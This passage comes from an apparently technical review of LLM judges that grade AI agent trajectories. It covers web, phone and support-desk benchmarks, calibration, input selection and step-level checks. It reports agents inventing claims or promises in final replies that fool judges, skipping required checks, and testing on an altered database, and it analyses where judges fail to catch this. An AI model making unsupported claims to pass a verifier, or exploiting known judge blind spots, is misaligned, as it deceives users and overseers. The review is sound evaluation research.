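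Their own method, Confidence Reasoning Graphs, starts from the claim that the agent accomplished its task. A model splits this claim into smaller ones that must all be true for the task to succeed, and restates general claims in terms of the particular task. It then lists evidence from the trajectory for and against each final claim, and notes where evidence is missing. In separate calls, the judge gives a confidence *c* for each final claim, and the method multiplies them:

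P(success) ≈ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

In one run, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. This involved creating a case, setting its status, creating and linking a survey task, updating that task's status and notifying the employee. The judge gave each of the corresponding claims a confidence between 0.93 and 0.96. Multiplying these confidences gave 0.71, and further claims about policy and record-keeping lowered the final estimate to 0.58, although the run had succeeded.

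| Method and judge | ECE, SWE-bench | ECE, EnterpriseOps | ECE, SkillsBench | AUROC, SWE-bench | AUROC, EnterpriseOps | AUROC, SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, Qwen | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Stated confidence, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Ten votes, Qwen | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Graph, Qwen | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
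| Graph, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Judges that stated their confidence directly were badly overconfident, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the EnterpriseOps-Gym runs no better than chance. The graphs reduced calibration error in every case and improved GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking on all three benchmarks. They made Qwen's ranking worse on SWE-bench Verified and hardly changed it on the other two.

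The improvement in calibration comes largely from multiplying the claim scores. King and colleagues compared ways of combining the same scores on a development set of EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks. Averaging gave an ECE of 0.51 and multiplying gave 0.13, though averaging had a slightly better AUROC (0.71 against 0.67). Multiplying several numbers below 1 lowers an overconfident estimate, but it can lower it too much. If two claims overlap, the method counts the same doubt twice. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the graphs gave EnterpriseOps-Gym runs an average success probability of 15%, but 39% of the runs had succeeded.

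The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Qwen's graphs scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 on the three benchmarks. Always answering with a benchmark's overall success rate *p* gives a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. By this measure, the graphs did about as well as that constant answer, but they didn't use the labelled runs that are normally needed to know the success rate.

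A developer with some labelled runs can correct overconfidence more cheaply with temperature scaling, which fits a single number that moves all of a judge's probabilities towards or away from 50%. After King and colleagues fitted it on the development set, the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence fell from 0.49 to 0.16 on EnterpriseOps-Gym and from 0.41 to 0.14 on SkillsBench, but stayed at about 0.19 on SWE-bench Verified. The graphs still had lower ECE after the same scaling, at 0.07, 0.06 and 0.13 respectively. They cost 4 to 7 cents per run with Qwen and let a user trace a low estimate to a particular claim. In the run with the rejected status, a user could have found the agent's correction and overruled the judge.

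### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) announced a method based on token probabilities in April and published the paper, *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, in July. The judge reads two runs of the same task and scores each on a scale from 1 to 20, written as letters so that each score is one token. The method then ignores which score the judge would print and takes the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

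R = Σ p(v) · φ(v)

where *v* runs over the score tokens and φ(*v*) is the number each stands for. Suppose that, on a 5-point scale, the judge puts 90% on 5 and 10% on 4 for one run, and 55% and 45% for the other. It would print 5 for both, but the weighted scores are 4.90 and 4.55. The full method also averages over repeated evaluations and over three criteria, which cover the task's requirements, the output format and signs of errors.

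Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score a pair of agent runs 100 times. Both agents had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its results with those of the new query. The other made this comparison on an altered copy of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. Printed scores from 1 to 5 ranked the successful run higher 12 times and tied 88 times. Weighted scores on the same scale ranked it higher 69 times and lower 31 times. On the 20-point scale, the counts were 77 and 23. Breaking the ties at random would have made the printed scores right about 56 times, compared with 69 for the weighted scores on the same scale, so the weighted scores add information.

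Across pairs of runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a single evaluation with weighted scores ranked the successful run higher 74.7% of the time. Accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% with any one of the three criteria, and 78.3% with all three. This measure resembles AUROC, but it only compares runs of the same task, so it does not show how well the scores would work as verdicts on individual runs. For example, a judge could give the successful run 18 and the failed run 15 on an easy task, and 9 and 6 on a hard one. It would rank both pairs correctly, but no single threshold would separate the successes from the failures.

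The scores are useful for choosing among several attempts. When GPT-5.5 attempted each Terminal-Bench task five times, a single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and the attempt the method selected succeeded 86.5% of the time. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. The April announcement reports a rise from 81.8% to 86.4% with a different agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6.

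Many leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, do not return token probabilities. As a workaround, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs in a pair and gave it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose token probabilities they could read. This method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for the scores GPT-5.5 wrote itself. But the comparison counts ties as errors, and GPT-5.5 gave both runs the same score in 10.9% of pairs. Breaking those ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 80.4%, so the workaround was no more accurate than random tie-breaking.

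The probability that a model answers "true" may be less informative than its probabilities across a scale. On videos of robots, Kwok and colleagues compared TOPReward, which uses the probability of "true", with their own method, which uses a 20-point scale. TOPReward's probability tended to reach 1.0 almost at once, even in attempts that later failed. TOPReward identified the video with more progress in 74.7% of pairs, compared with 81.5% for a single evaluation on the 20-point scale. It is an open question whether the same holds for verdicts on web or coding runs.

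### Reasoning, repetition and worked examples

More reasoning has not reliably made judges of agent runs more accurate. When King and colleagues raised Qwen's reasoning effort from low to very high, the graphs' AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.79, while generated tokens nearly doubled. Shi and colleagues found that a tool-using judge on GPT-5 mini had an F1 of 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. For DeepSeek-V3.2, turning reasoning on made almost no difference. Neither experiment compares asking for the verdict immediately with asking for an analysis first. The best evidence for reasoning first still comes from chat answers, where GPT-4 approved fewer wrong solutions to a math problem if it solved the problem before grading.

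Repeated sampling helps only with errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a judge misreads a screenshot the same way every time, all ten votes will be wrong. In King and colleagues' experiment, the vote of ten had a lower AUROC than a single stated confidence on two of the three benchmarks. Li found that judges of code patches usually repeated their verdicts, which may explain this result, since a vote adds little when the verdicts rarely change. Repetition helps more with graded scores. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised the accuracy of Kwok and colleagues' weighted scores on Terminal-Bench pairs from 74.7% to 77.5%, and most of the gain came from the first few repetitions.

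There is even less evidence on worked examples, meaning sample runs with their correct verdicts. The direct prompts of Shi and colleagues and of King and colleagues contain none. Zheng and colleagues tested examples on pairs of chat answers and found that adding three raised the share of pairs on which GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders from 65.0% to 77.5%. They cautioned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. The examples also made each call about four times as expensive. Examples of agent runs would cost more, because each one is a long trajectory. Even without examples, King and colleagues had to leave out runs that did not fit into Qwen's context window of 262,000 tokens.

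## Choosing what the judge reads

Before a judge can give a verdict, its designer has to turn the trajectory into a prompt. Lù and colleagues write this step as a function

p = R(o₁, r₁, a₁, …, oₙ)

where *p* is the text and images that the judge receives. No judge, however capable, can use evidence that *R* leaves out.

### What each input hides

The agent's final reply is the shortest input and the easiest to fake. A judge that reads only the reply can detect a false claim only if it contradicts the task. The reply can mislead even a judge that also sees screenshots. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress?* that invented claims in final replies were a main reason why the judge built by He and colleagues accepted failed runs. OSU NLP, the Ohio State group that maintains their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, therefore tells users to leave the reply out. But without the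 reply, a judge can't tell when an agent finds the right page and then copies the wrong price into its answer.

The last screen doesn't show what happened earlier in the run. In a case from *VeriCUA* (2026), a phone agent gave a plausible answer about a park, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. Two of three judges accepted the run. Relying on the last screen can also cause false rejections when an agent finishes the task and then moves to another page. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* examines 48 phone runs that at least four of five judge designs misjudged when using GPT-5-mini. In 12 of them, the judges gave the last screen too much weight and missed evidence that the agent had already succeeded.

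A judge shown every screen still can't see changes that no screen displays. In *VeriCUA*, one agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. The device's media store contained the extra clips, but both comparison judges accepted the run.

An action history can expose a missing step, but it doesn't show whether an action worked. A click on "Save" looks the same whether the site stored the form or displayed an error. The judge also learns little from a click recorded only as screen coordinates. For three of their agents, Xue and colleagues added the page element's label to each action, so the judge could see, for example, that the agent had typed an address into the "Email" field.

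The agent's reasoning explains its actions but also includes its misunderstandings. In one of Lù and colleagues' runs, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted this. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a model to condense the agent's text, keeping what the agent observed and did but removing its plans. This prevents a judge from mistaking an intention for an action, but it would not remove a false observation like the one about the product.

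Web pages also have an accessibility tree, a text outline of their elements that browsers produce for screen readers. The tree can reveal things that a screenshot misses. One final screen in *VeriCUA* showed cheap shoes, as the user wanted, but according to the tree, the page was a keyword search instead of the shop's category page and included prices above the limit. The tree leaves out how things look, though, so a judge that reads only the tree cannot tell whether a cereal box has a cartoon character on it unless the shop describes its pictures in words.

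A judge that reads a summary can't see what the summary leaves out. The judge in NNetNav reads another model's descriptions of how the page changed at each step. In Lù and colleagues' tests, its precision was 52.5%, compared with 67.7% for a judge that used the same model but read the agent's actions, its reasoning and the final accessibility tree. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because NNetNav also uses a different prompt and a graded rating.

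### A run with 100 screenshots

Runs by Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, often contained more than 100 screenshots. The table gives an estimate of the size of such a run, assuming round numbers of tokens per step. Actual token counts depend on the model, the image resolution and the pages.

| Input | Assumed tokens per step | Tokens for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 30 | 3,000 |
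| Agent's reasoning | 150 | 15,000 |
| Screenshots | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Accessibility trees | 5,000 | 500,000 |

With these numbers, all the actions and reasoning plus the last screenshot take 19,000 tokens. The trees alone would not fit into the 262,000-token context window that limited King and colleagues' judge. The screenshots would fit, but the judge would have to find the one or two that matter among a hundred. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that this search gets harder as runs get longer.

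### Screenshot, page text or both

Giving the judge more input does not always improve its verdicts. Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge the agent's actions and reasoning, and varied whether it also saw the final screenshot, the final accessibility tree, both or neither. The last two columns are calculated from precision and recall, and show how many runs the judge would accept in a set with 100 successful runs.

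| Final state shown as | Precision | Recall | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 78 | 43 |
| Tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 86 | 54 |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 82 | 50 |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 74 | 48 |

With the screenshot, the judge accepted more successful runs and fewer failed ones than it did with no view of the page. With the tree instead, it accepted more of both. Giving it the screenshot and the tree together lowered precision by 2.4 points compared with the screenshot alone, raised recall by 3.4, and hardly changed F1 (70.6 against 70.8). The test set has only about 300 successful runs, so differences of this size could be chance. They are thin evidence for Lù and colleagues' conclusion that extra information distracts the judge.

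The tree's advantage in recall is more consistent. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL also recognized more successes with the tree than with the screenshot. Each model's precision differed by less than two points between the two, and GPT-4o's was higher with the tree. Perhaps the most surprising result is that the judge still recognized 74% of the successes with neither the tree nor the screenshot, which suggests that many of its verdicts rested on the agent's own account.

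### WebJudge

A designer can also choose screenshots based on the task. Xue and colleagues did this with WebJudge, the automatic judge for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. WebJudge works in three steps.

1. A model lists the key points that the task states explicitly, without adding any of its own. Words such as "cheapest" or "newest" become a requirement to use the site's sorting function.
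2. The model looks at each screenshot separately, describes it and scores its relevance to the key points from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score 3 or more.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the action history and the kept screenshots with the reasons for keeping them, then answers "success" or "failure".

WebJudge doesn't read the agent's reasoning or its final reply. Its last prompt has strict rules for filters. If the user wants products from $25 to $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0 to $200, the run fails. The run also fails if the agent types all the requirements into a search box, because the results might not meet them.

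The selection shortens the final prompt but does not reduce the total reading. A run with 100 screenshots needs 102 calls, and the model still sees every image once. A mistake in the second step is also hard to correct. If the model gives a 2 to the only screenshot that shows an error message, the final call never receives it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* proposes scoring each screenshot against each requirement and keeping the best few per requirement, so that evidence about one requirement cannot crowd out evidence about another.

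Xue and colleagues had at least two people label every run by six agents, with a third settling disagreements, and measured how often each judge matched the labels.

| Judge | Screenshots | Other input from the run | Agreement, GPT-4o | Agreement, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | All | Final reply | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Pan and colleagues | Last | Actions, final reply | 79.4% | 79.5% |
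| WebJudge | Selected | Actions | 83.6% | 85.7% |

The first row covers only five agents because SeeAct gives no final reply. On those five, WebJudge with GPT-4o averaged 82.9%, still well ahead. Always answering "failure" would have matched the labels on 61% of all runs and on about 70% of runs by the four weakest agents.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from selecting screenshots, because WebJudge also uses a list of key points and strict rules about filters, and it isn't given the final reply. Results on longer runs give some evidence that the selection helps. On Operator's runs, both older judges agreed with people less often as the number of steps grew, while WebJudge's agreement stayed relatively high even at 80 steps. But Operator took nearly twice as many steps on tasks it failed, so long runs include more failures, and a lenient judge would do worse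 on failed runs of any length.

WebJudge overstated the success rates of all six agents when it used GPT-4o, by an average of 7.8 percentage points, and understated them all when it used o4-mini, by an average of 3.8 points. When the evaluation was repeated three times with GPT-4o, the success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points.

The strictness caused larger errors on other benchmarks. On the runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled, the o4-mini version reached a precision of 82.0%, against 73.7% for the GPT-4o version, but it understated success rates by 10.5 points on average. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent on WebArena, its verdicts gave a success rate of 33.3%, where the experts found 55.1%, so it accepted at most about 60% of the successful runs. The prompt may contribute to this, because the general-purpose version that Xue and colleagues wrote for use beyond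 their own benchmark includes an instruction to fail an agent that repeats actions without making progress. The experts recorded repetition separately, and a run with some wasted steps could still count as a success.

To cut the cost of the second step, Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to describe and score the screenshots, using examples from larger models that had done the same job. A general-purpose model still lists the key points and gives the verdict, so each run needs only two calls to it, but the judge no longer relies on prompting alone. This version agreed with people 87.0% of the time. It also beat the untrained version with o4-mini on the three agents whose runs were not in the training data, averaging 86.0% agreement compared with 84.1%.

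### Agents near the top of the scale

Operator, the best of the six agents, succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* shows how far the scores have risen. Careerflow is the benchmark's official partner for human evaluation. On 22 November 2026, its copy of the leaderboard listed Hark's agent Handoff at 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator at 97.3%, a difference of about one task out of 300. These scores come from human evaluation, which is the leaderboard's primary measure, though developers must also submit a WebJudge result.

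Because agreement depends on the base rate, the 85% figure does not carry over to such agents, and the judge's error rates are a better guide. For Operator, WebJudge with o4-mini disagreed with people on 16.3% of the runs and reported a success rate 3.0 points too low. It must therefore have wrongly rejected 9.65% of all runs and wrongly accepted 6.65%, which gives a recall of 84% and a false acceptance rate of 17%. If *p* is an agent's true success rate, the judge would report

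0.84*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*)

The judge would give a perfect agent a score of about 84%, an agent that succeeds 97.67% of the time about 83%, and one that succeeds 88% of the time about 76%. With 300 tasks, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about three points, so the scores could distinguish agents whose true success rates are roughly ten points apart, such as 97% and 85%, but not 97% and 95%.

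This assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on every agent. The scores in Steel's *online mind2web*, a tracker of published results, suggest larger errors on some later agents. Human graders gave Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 69.0% and Claude 4.0 61.0%, while WebJudge gave them 57.3% and 47.7%. Yutori, which competes with both, supplied these figures.

WebJudge could still reduce the human work. If its error rates were the same as when it judged Operator, it would reject about 52 of the 300 runs of an agent with a 97.67% success rate, including about six of the seven real failures. People could review those 52 runs instead of all 300, but would miss about one failure.

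Researchers still use this type of judge to compare weaker agents, sometimes over small differences. In *StructAgent*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) graded agents on the related Mind2Web benchmark with a WebJudge-style prompt and reported that their own agent led 47.3% to 46.0% with one model and 52.3% to 51.7% with another. These leads of 1.3 and 0.6 points are about as large as the variation Xue and colleagues saw when they repeated the same evaluation. *Online Mind2Web*'s maintainers plan to revise its simple tasks once agents saturate the benchmark.

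### Which inputs worked best on phone runs

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* compares inputs more systematically. Its August 2026 benchmark, Mobile-JudgeBench, contains 931 labelled runs by four agents in 68 Android apps. The researchers tested six judge designs, each on the same five models.

| Judge design | What it reads | Mean accuracy | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
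| Simple baseline | Actions, up to 48 screenshots | 87.7% | 84.9–90.9% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, its elements as text, summary of the steps | 86.1% | 82.8–89.3% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked | 85.5% | 80.1–90.6% |
| AndroidArena | Actions and screen elements, as text | 84.7% | 79.0–88.2% |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots in a sliding window, checked against sub-goals | 81.0% | 78.1–83.7% |
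| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its elements as text | 79.6% | 76.4–83.8% |

On average, the simple baseline did best and the design that shows the judge only the final state did worst. The text-only design came within three points of the baseline. Among the top four designs, the choice of model accounted for 49% of the variance in accuracy and the choice of design for 11%.

The researchers then varied the baseline's screenshots while keeping the total pixel count roughly constant. The sizes below are fractions of the original image area.

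| Maximum screenshots | Size of each | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 82.3% | 86.6% |

The middle settings did best. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so for nearly all runs the last two settings contain the same screenshots and differ only in resolution. The drop in the last row is therefore mainly a warning against shrinking images too far, and does not show that too many screenshots confuse a judge.

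How the screenshots were chosen made no visible difference on these short runs. With a limit of eight screenshots, the judge was 89.6% accurate when they were evenly spaced and 89.3% accurate when the selection favoured informative moments, such as text entry or a change of app. The runs were too short to show the advantage that WebJudge seems to have on long runs.

Adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8%, and adding the screen elements as well raised it to 89.9%. Qwen gained at most 0.3 points. The researchers conclude that a judge with enough screenshots doesn't need this extra text, but they report results only for three screenshots.

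### Verdicts as training rewards

A better judge should also provide better rewards for training an agent. The same researchers tested this by training UI-TARS-7B, a small phone agent, on easy tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark. The agent received a reward of 1 for each accepted run and 0 otherwise. Only the source of the reward differed between versions. Three versions used the baseline judge with different models, and one used AndroidWorld's rule-based checker.

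| Source of the reward | Accuracy of its verdicts | Success, easy tasks, best checkpoint | Success, all tasks, best checkpoint | Success, all tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Judge on GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| Judge on GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Judge on Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

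More accurate rewards went with better agents, but the evidence is weaker than the matching ranks of the four reward sources suggest. The checker also scored the final tests, so the agent trained on its rewards had learned to satisfy the same program that graded it. Excluding the checker leaves a comparison between one judge at 92.2% and two at 88.8%. The reported computing time, about 100 GPU-hours per reward source, corresponds to a single training run for each, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs.

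GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges but made different errors. GPT-5.2's precision was 93.7% and Qwen's was 80.2%, so a larger share of the runs Qwen passed had actually failed. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 as judge was better when comparing each agent's highest-scoring checkpoint, which would fit the view that rewarding failed runs does the most harm. However, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

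When the judges were used to rank agents instead of training them, a judge's precision did not predict how well it ranked them. The researchers ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, once with the human labels and once with each of the 30 judges. Judges with higher accuracy came closer to the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.89), but precision was unrelated to how close a judge came (0.00). A judge can get high precision by accepting only obvious successes, but it then underrates any agent whose successes are less obvious.

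### When part of the run is missing

The agent's own software sometimes removes detail before the judge's designer chooses what the judge will read. It may record ten clicks as one "book flight" action, hand part of the task to a second agent and keep only the answer, or delete old steps to save space. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how these changes affect verdicts. They took runs that a judge had assessed correctly from the full record, hid part of the record in one of these ways, and asked the judge again. The tests covered seven models, four benchmarks and four ways of prompting. The benchmarks include questions about safety and about single steps, so the results may differ for verdicts on whole tasks.

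Across all the prompts, judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts when several steps were merged into one action, 30.9% when a second agent's work was hidden and 20.3% when older steps were missing, either by answering wrongly or by giving no usable verdict. With the direct prompt, they lost only 16.4%, 17.3% and 14.1%, but nearly all of those losses were wrong answers. When Sheshanarayana and Goli asked the judge to identify its evidence first and check that it was sufficient, it lost 34.5% of its correct verdicts after steps were merged. Only 10.6% became wrong, and in the other 24.0% the judge gave no usable verdict. A developer can send runs without a usable verdict to a person, but wrong verdicts from the direct prompt look the same as correct ones.

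These rates overstate the loss of accuracy because the experiment followed only verdicts that were correct at first, so it missed any wrong verdicts that became right when the record changed. Part of the loss also comes from judges giving different verdicts on the same record. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, asking the judge again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts.

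Most of the loss seems to come from the missing evidence, since restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts in the main experiment. In the smaller test, restoring the full steps recovered 74% to 83%, while restoring only the names of the actions and tools, in order, recovered 34% to 54%. A list of names therefore replaces only part of the missing evidence, so software that shortens an agent's history should keep the original steps where a judge can read them.

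## Asking about steps and requirements instead of the whole run

A judge with the full record of a run can still overlook a fault, because with a direct prompt it has to decide only whether the agent completed the task. Two common alternatives are to have the judge check every step against the procedure the agent should have followed, and to give it a rubric, a list of requirements to check one by one.

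### A refund without the eligibility check

A customer asks an online shop for a refund. The shop's procedure tells its agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm that the order is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount and then reply. Suppose the agent skips the eligibility check, but the order happens to be eligible and the refund is correct. The customer gets the same money and the same message as after a correct run, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell that the agent skipped the check. The next time the agent skips it, it may refund an order that is too old to qualify.

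A check of the final database, like the one τ-bench uses for its reward, would pass this run, so checking steps is useful only if the developer wants to count the run as a failure.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk to measure how well judges detect faults of this kind. A scripted agent handles refund requests correctly. A program then makes one change to a correct run, called the clean parent, and replays the changed actions, so every tool result in the faulty run is genuine. The desk lets the agent refund an order without checking eligibility, as a real payment system might. The test set has 400 runs: 100 clean runs and 50 for each of six faults.

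Two judges ran on the same open-weight model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The outcome judge read the request and the reply and had to decide whether the reply resolved the request. The step judge read the whole run and had to check each step against the procedure. Recall here is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags.

| Fault | Reply | Recall, outcome judge | Recall, step judge | Paired discrimination, outcome judge | Paired discrimination, step judge |
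|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | Unchanged | 34% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | Unchanged | 34% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | Unchanged | 74% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | Unchanged | 76% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Replaced | 100% | 96% | 0.66 | 0.96 |
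| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Extended | 50% | 18% | 0.16 | 0.18 |

### Paired discrimination

By recall alone, the outcome judge seems to detect three quarters of the refunds made without an eligibility check. But its input for those runs is identical to its input for their clean parents, so it cannot be detecting anything. Paired discrimination exposes this. Let *v*(τ) be 1 if the judge flags run τ and 0 if it does not, and let τᵢ⁰ be the clean parent of faulty run τᵢ. Over *n* pairs,

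Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [v(τᵢ) − v(τᵢ⁰)]

Δ is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge that flags everything gets 0. Mohammadi calculated Δ on the 251 of 300 faulty runs whose parents the judges had also ruled on.

The outcome judge's recall on the first four faults only reflects its tendency to flag certain kinds of run, even when they are clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent had to escalate because the order was too old, not refundable or not the customer's. Two of the faults can occur only where a refund is due, so most runs that contain them are of the kind this judge flags anyway, which is why its recall on them is 74% and 76%.

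Sorting the faults by their consequences does not solve the problem. The outcome judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45% of the others. Subtracting the rate on clean parents leaves 39 and 5 percentage points, and all of that remainder comes from the two faults that change the reply, so the gap does not show that the judge is sensitive to serious faults.

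The step judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but with a sample of that size, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a company's runs were faulty, only 55% of the runs it flagged would contain a fault. For the outcome judge, which flagged 33 of the clean runs, the figure would be 9%.

Mohammadi also gave the step judge's prompt to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its paired discrimination was about zero, despite a recall of 99% and an F1 of 0.85. Still, in 222 of the 297 faulty runs that it flagged, it pointed to the step that the program had changed. The experiment used only one prompt, so a different wording might have made the small model more selective.

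### Invented promises

The step judge was weak at catching made-up claims in the agent's closing message. In the last row of the table, the agent follows the procedure and then adds one of four made-up sentences to its reply, for example that it has also cancelled a subscription linked to the order. No subscription appears in any tool result. The judge went through all six steps and concluded with 92% confidence that the agent had followed the procedure.

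The judge's prompt included the rule that the agent must assert only what its observations support. In 39 of its 41 misses the judge discussed the reply, and in 11 it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. It flagged the invented promise of a €10 voucher in all 8 runs that contained it, but flagged the other three invented sentences only once in a combined 42 runs. The overall recall of 18% therefore depends largely on how often the voucher sentence appears in the test set.

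### Separating what the judge reads from what it is asked

The two judges differ in both their input and their instructions. Mohammadi separated the effects of these two differences by testing all four combinations with the same output format. On the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, a judge that read only the reply could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones under either instruction, as expected. A judge that read all the steps scored 0.69 when told to judge only the reply and 1.00 when told to check each step.

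The missing 0.31 came from two faults, invented product codes and repeated order lookups. When asked only about the reply, the judge flagged 32 of the 50 requests with an invented code and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups, but it flagged every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount. With the full record, the judge could catch the faults involving money without being told to check the steps, but that instruction helped it catch lapses that look harmless. Neither instruction solved the problem of invented promises, where discrimination was 0.26 when the judge was asked about the reply and 0.18 when it was asked to check the steps.

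These tests used the same model and prompts but a newer version of the software that serves the model. The outcome judge's recall on the four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although its input had not changed. Its paired discrimination was zero both times. The step judge gave the same verdict as before in 392 of 400 cases.

### Injected faults and an agent's own faults

Each injected fault breaks one rule at one step, and the six types are equally common. A real agent's mistakes are less uniform. When Mohammadi used the 14-billion-parameter model as the agent for 60 requests, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and the agent had stopped too early in all of them. The checker cannot detect a repeated lookup or an invented promise, so it may have missed other faults.

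The step judge flagged 6 of these 13 runs, although it had flagged 44 of 50 injected early stops on the same software. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that read like a resolution. The program that injects early stops never produces such a reply, because it always uses the same message, in which the agent promises to get back to the customer. The outcome judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, compared with 4 for the step judge. The numbers are small, and the same model acted as agent and judge, but a high score on injected faults does not guarantee a high score on natural ones.

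The injected refunds of a wrong amount also contain an extra clue. The agent refunds one amount but tells the customer another, because the program leaves the original reply in place. Whenever the real agent issued a refund, it stated the amount it had paid.

### Judging a step before the next one happens

Mohammadi's step judge reads a finished run in one call, but a judge meant to stop an agent mid-task must evaluate each step before the later ones happen. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) tested judges this way in *Counsel*, using customer-service runs from τ-bench and data-analysis runs from DA-Code, a coding benchmark. The judge receives the conversation up to the current step, without its earlier verdicts, and outputs whether the step contains an error and why.

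Three experienced data scientists then reviewed the flagged steps with the whole run in front of them. The percentages below are calculated from their labels.

| Judge | Steps flagged | Step contains an error | Error also explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

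The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% and 65%. Either way, more than a third of the flags come with a wrong explanation or point to a step that was fine, which limits their use for debugging. Reasoning effort made a large difference here, but not in the experiments on whole-run verdicts.

Of the three judges, Qwen3 was most often right when it flagged a step, but it found only 216 real errors, while GPT-OSS-120B with high effort found 362. The annotators did not review runs that no judge had flagged, so the number of errors that all three missed is unknown.

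A judge that can't see the later steps can mistake unfinished work for an error. In one DA-Code run, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step too early. To prevent this, the prompt tells the judge to assume that the agent will do what it has announced, unless the current step is the last. The prompt also tells the judge to flag any unnecessary or repeated action, so many runs with a flagged step will still succeed. A developer who wants a verdict on the task therefore can't fail every run that has a flagged step.

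### Checking one requirement at a time

A rubric could include an item for a weakness such as the invented promises, for example "the reply promises only what the tool results support". Mohammadi did not test a separate check like this. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges answer such narrow questions. Its test set has 2,458 cases, each with an agent's output, one rubric item and a human label. The outputs are research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and coding runs averaging 49,400.

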